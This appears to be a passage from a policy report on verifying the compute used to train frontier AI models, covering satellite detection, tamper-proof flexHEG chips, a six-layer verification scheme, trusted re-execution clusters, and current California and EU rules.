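A company could also put the chips somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for analysing satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need cooling towers that would look odd on a small building, whereas a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. On the assumptions above, 10,000 chips would take about nine and a half months to reach California's threshold of 10^26, and 1,000 chips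 would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the same time. So unless the owner disguises it, satellites can probably find a site big enough to reach 10^26 within a year, but they can't be relied on to find one that is only big enough to reach 10^25.

A frontier developer seems more likely to hide a training run among its ordinary work than in a secret building, which would need its own suppliers, electricity contract and staff.

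### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. All data and instructions pass through this "guarantee processor", which can record and sign what the chip did. By combining records from many chips, the system could confirm that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys, and its owner could also set it to destroy the chip.

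The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as check them. It could, for example, pause a large training run until the developer had carried out a required test. The chip's owner might set the rules alone, or several governments might have to agree on them. The device could also stop the chip unless a software update arrived every few months. That would keep the security current, but whoever controlled the updates could switch off a company's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several parties before anyone can use powers like this.

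Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They want the whole design to be public and open to inspection because, as with hardware attestation, outsiders would have to trust the equipment and the factories that make it instead of the developer.

### Six layers of verification

No single method looks reliable enough for a treaty, so Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could check both declared and undeclared work, and a cheater would have to get past all six. Baker and colleagues describe how ready the layers are only qualitatively and give no dates.

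| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Cost or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Some versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them | Might require replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Possibly one device per chip |
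| Power meters and other sensors | The verifier compares measurements with declared work and re-runs samples | Technical problems remain, but existing sites could add the sensors | Many sensors, and secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report false declarations safely | Ready to set up | Cheap, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | The verifier looks for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Cheap, but people may lie convincingly |
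| Intelligence agencies | States collect evidence themselves | Already in use | Others can't easily check the findings |

Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024.

The six layers are not fully independent. Whistleblower programmes and interviews draw on the same employees, so a secret that only a few loyal people know could survive both. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and a large training run involving that many people would be hard to keep secret. But Baker and colleagues expect the number of people involved to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

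Much of the difficulty also comes from Baker and colleagues' assumption that a government, its chip designers, its cloud companies and its AI developers might all work together to deceive a foreign inspector. A US regulator that suspects one chief executive can usually trust the company that made the chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who trusts the chips' built-in performance counters doesn't need separate sensors to estimate how much work the chips did. Compute accounting for a single American developer could therefore begin with existing counters, cloud bills and sales records. Google is a harder case because it designs many of its own AI chips and runs the data centres that house them.

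### Secrecy, cost and smaller runs

The strongest practical objection to re-execution is secrecy, because it requires the developer's training code and data, which are among its most valuable possessions. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the verifier supplies and operates, so that it doesn't have to trust the developer's machines. The cluster sits in a room the developer guards. The developer's files can go in, but only a very small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail, can come out, so the developer doesn't have to trust the verifier to keep secrets. However, a verifier who receives only a "fail" will struggle to tell a rounding problem from a lie, and would need some way to ask for more detail.

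Checking a training run need not be expensive relative to the model's budget. If the computing for a run costs $100 million, re-running 3 per cent of it costs about $3 million before staff and equipment. Su and colleagues found that OVIG added 14.3 per cent to the total computing when a five-member committee checked 5 per cent of a run. Much of that increase comes from several members repeating the same work, and a regulator might reasonably settle for one or two members.

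Retrofitting matters because developers will go on using the chips they already own. Technicians cannot add security features inside a finished chip, but they can attach power meters and some network taps to existing servers. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper than one per chip, but less precise. The lower precision is tolerable for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but probably not for 10^25.

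Developers can increasingly spread training across several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this makes training harder to recognise from its pattern of activity, and it also weakens any method that relies on spotting large buildings. Counting chips from the factory onwards is less affected, because a chip counts towards its owner's total wherever it is. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so an equally dangerous hidden run will need a smaller share of the counted chips each year. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a particular capability forever, and see its role as giving people time to prepare defences.

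Some dangerous training already uses too little computing for any realistic power meter to detect. Fine-tuning, for example, can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original. A verifier can catch this in a declared model by re-running the last stage of training, but would mostly have to rely on employees to report it if it were done to a secret copy.

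### What regulators can ask for now

These methods are still mostly at the research stage. OVIG and SciCheck are both from 2026, and no frontier developer appears to have let an outsider repeat part of a major training run.

In both California and the EU, the law relies on the developer to calculate whether a model has crossed the threshold. The EU requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing it, or of learning that one will. A developer that miscounted or lied would not send the notice. In the United States, a 2023 executive order called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which would have helped to show who was using the chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

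The Commission could still begin checking, because it can demand documents from a developer. It could ask for a list of the developer's chips, its cloud bills and a breakdown of how it used that computing power, then check whether the totals roughly agree. At 100,000 chips, a check accurate to 5 per cent would miss some runs that the AI Act covers, but it would be more than any of these regulators is known to have tried.
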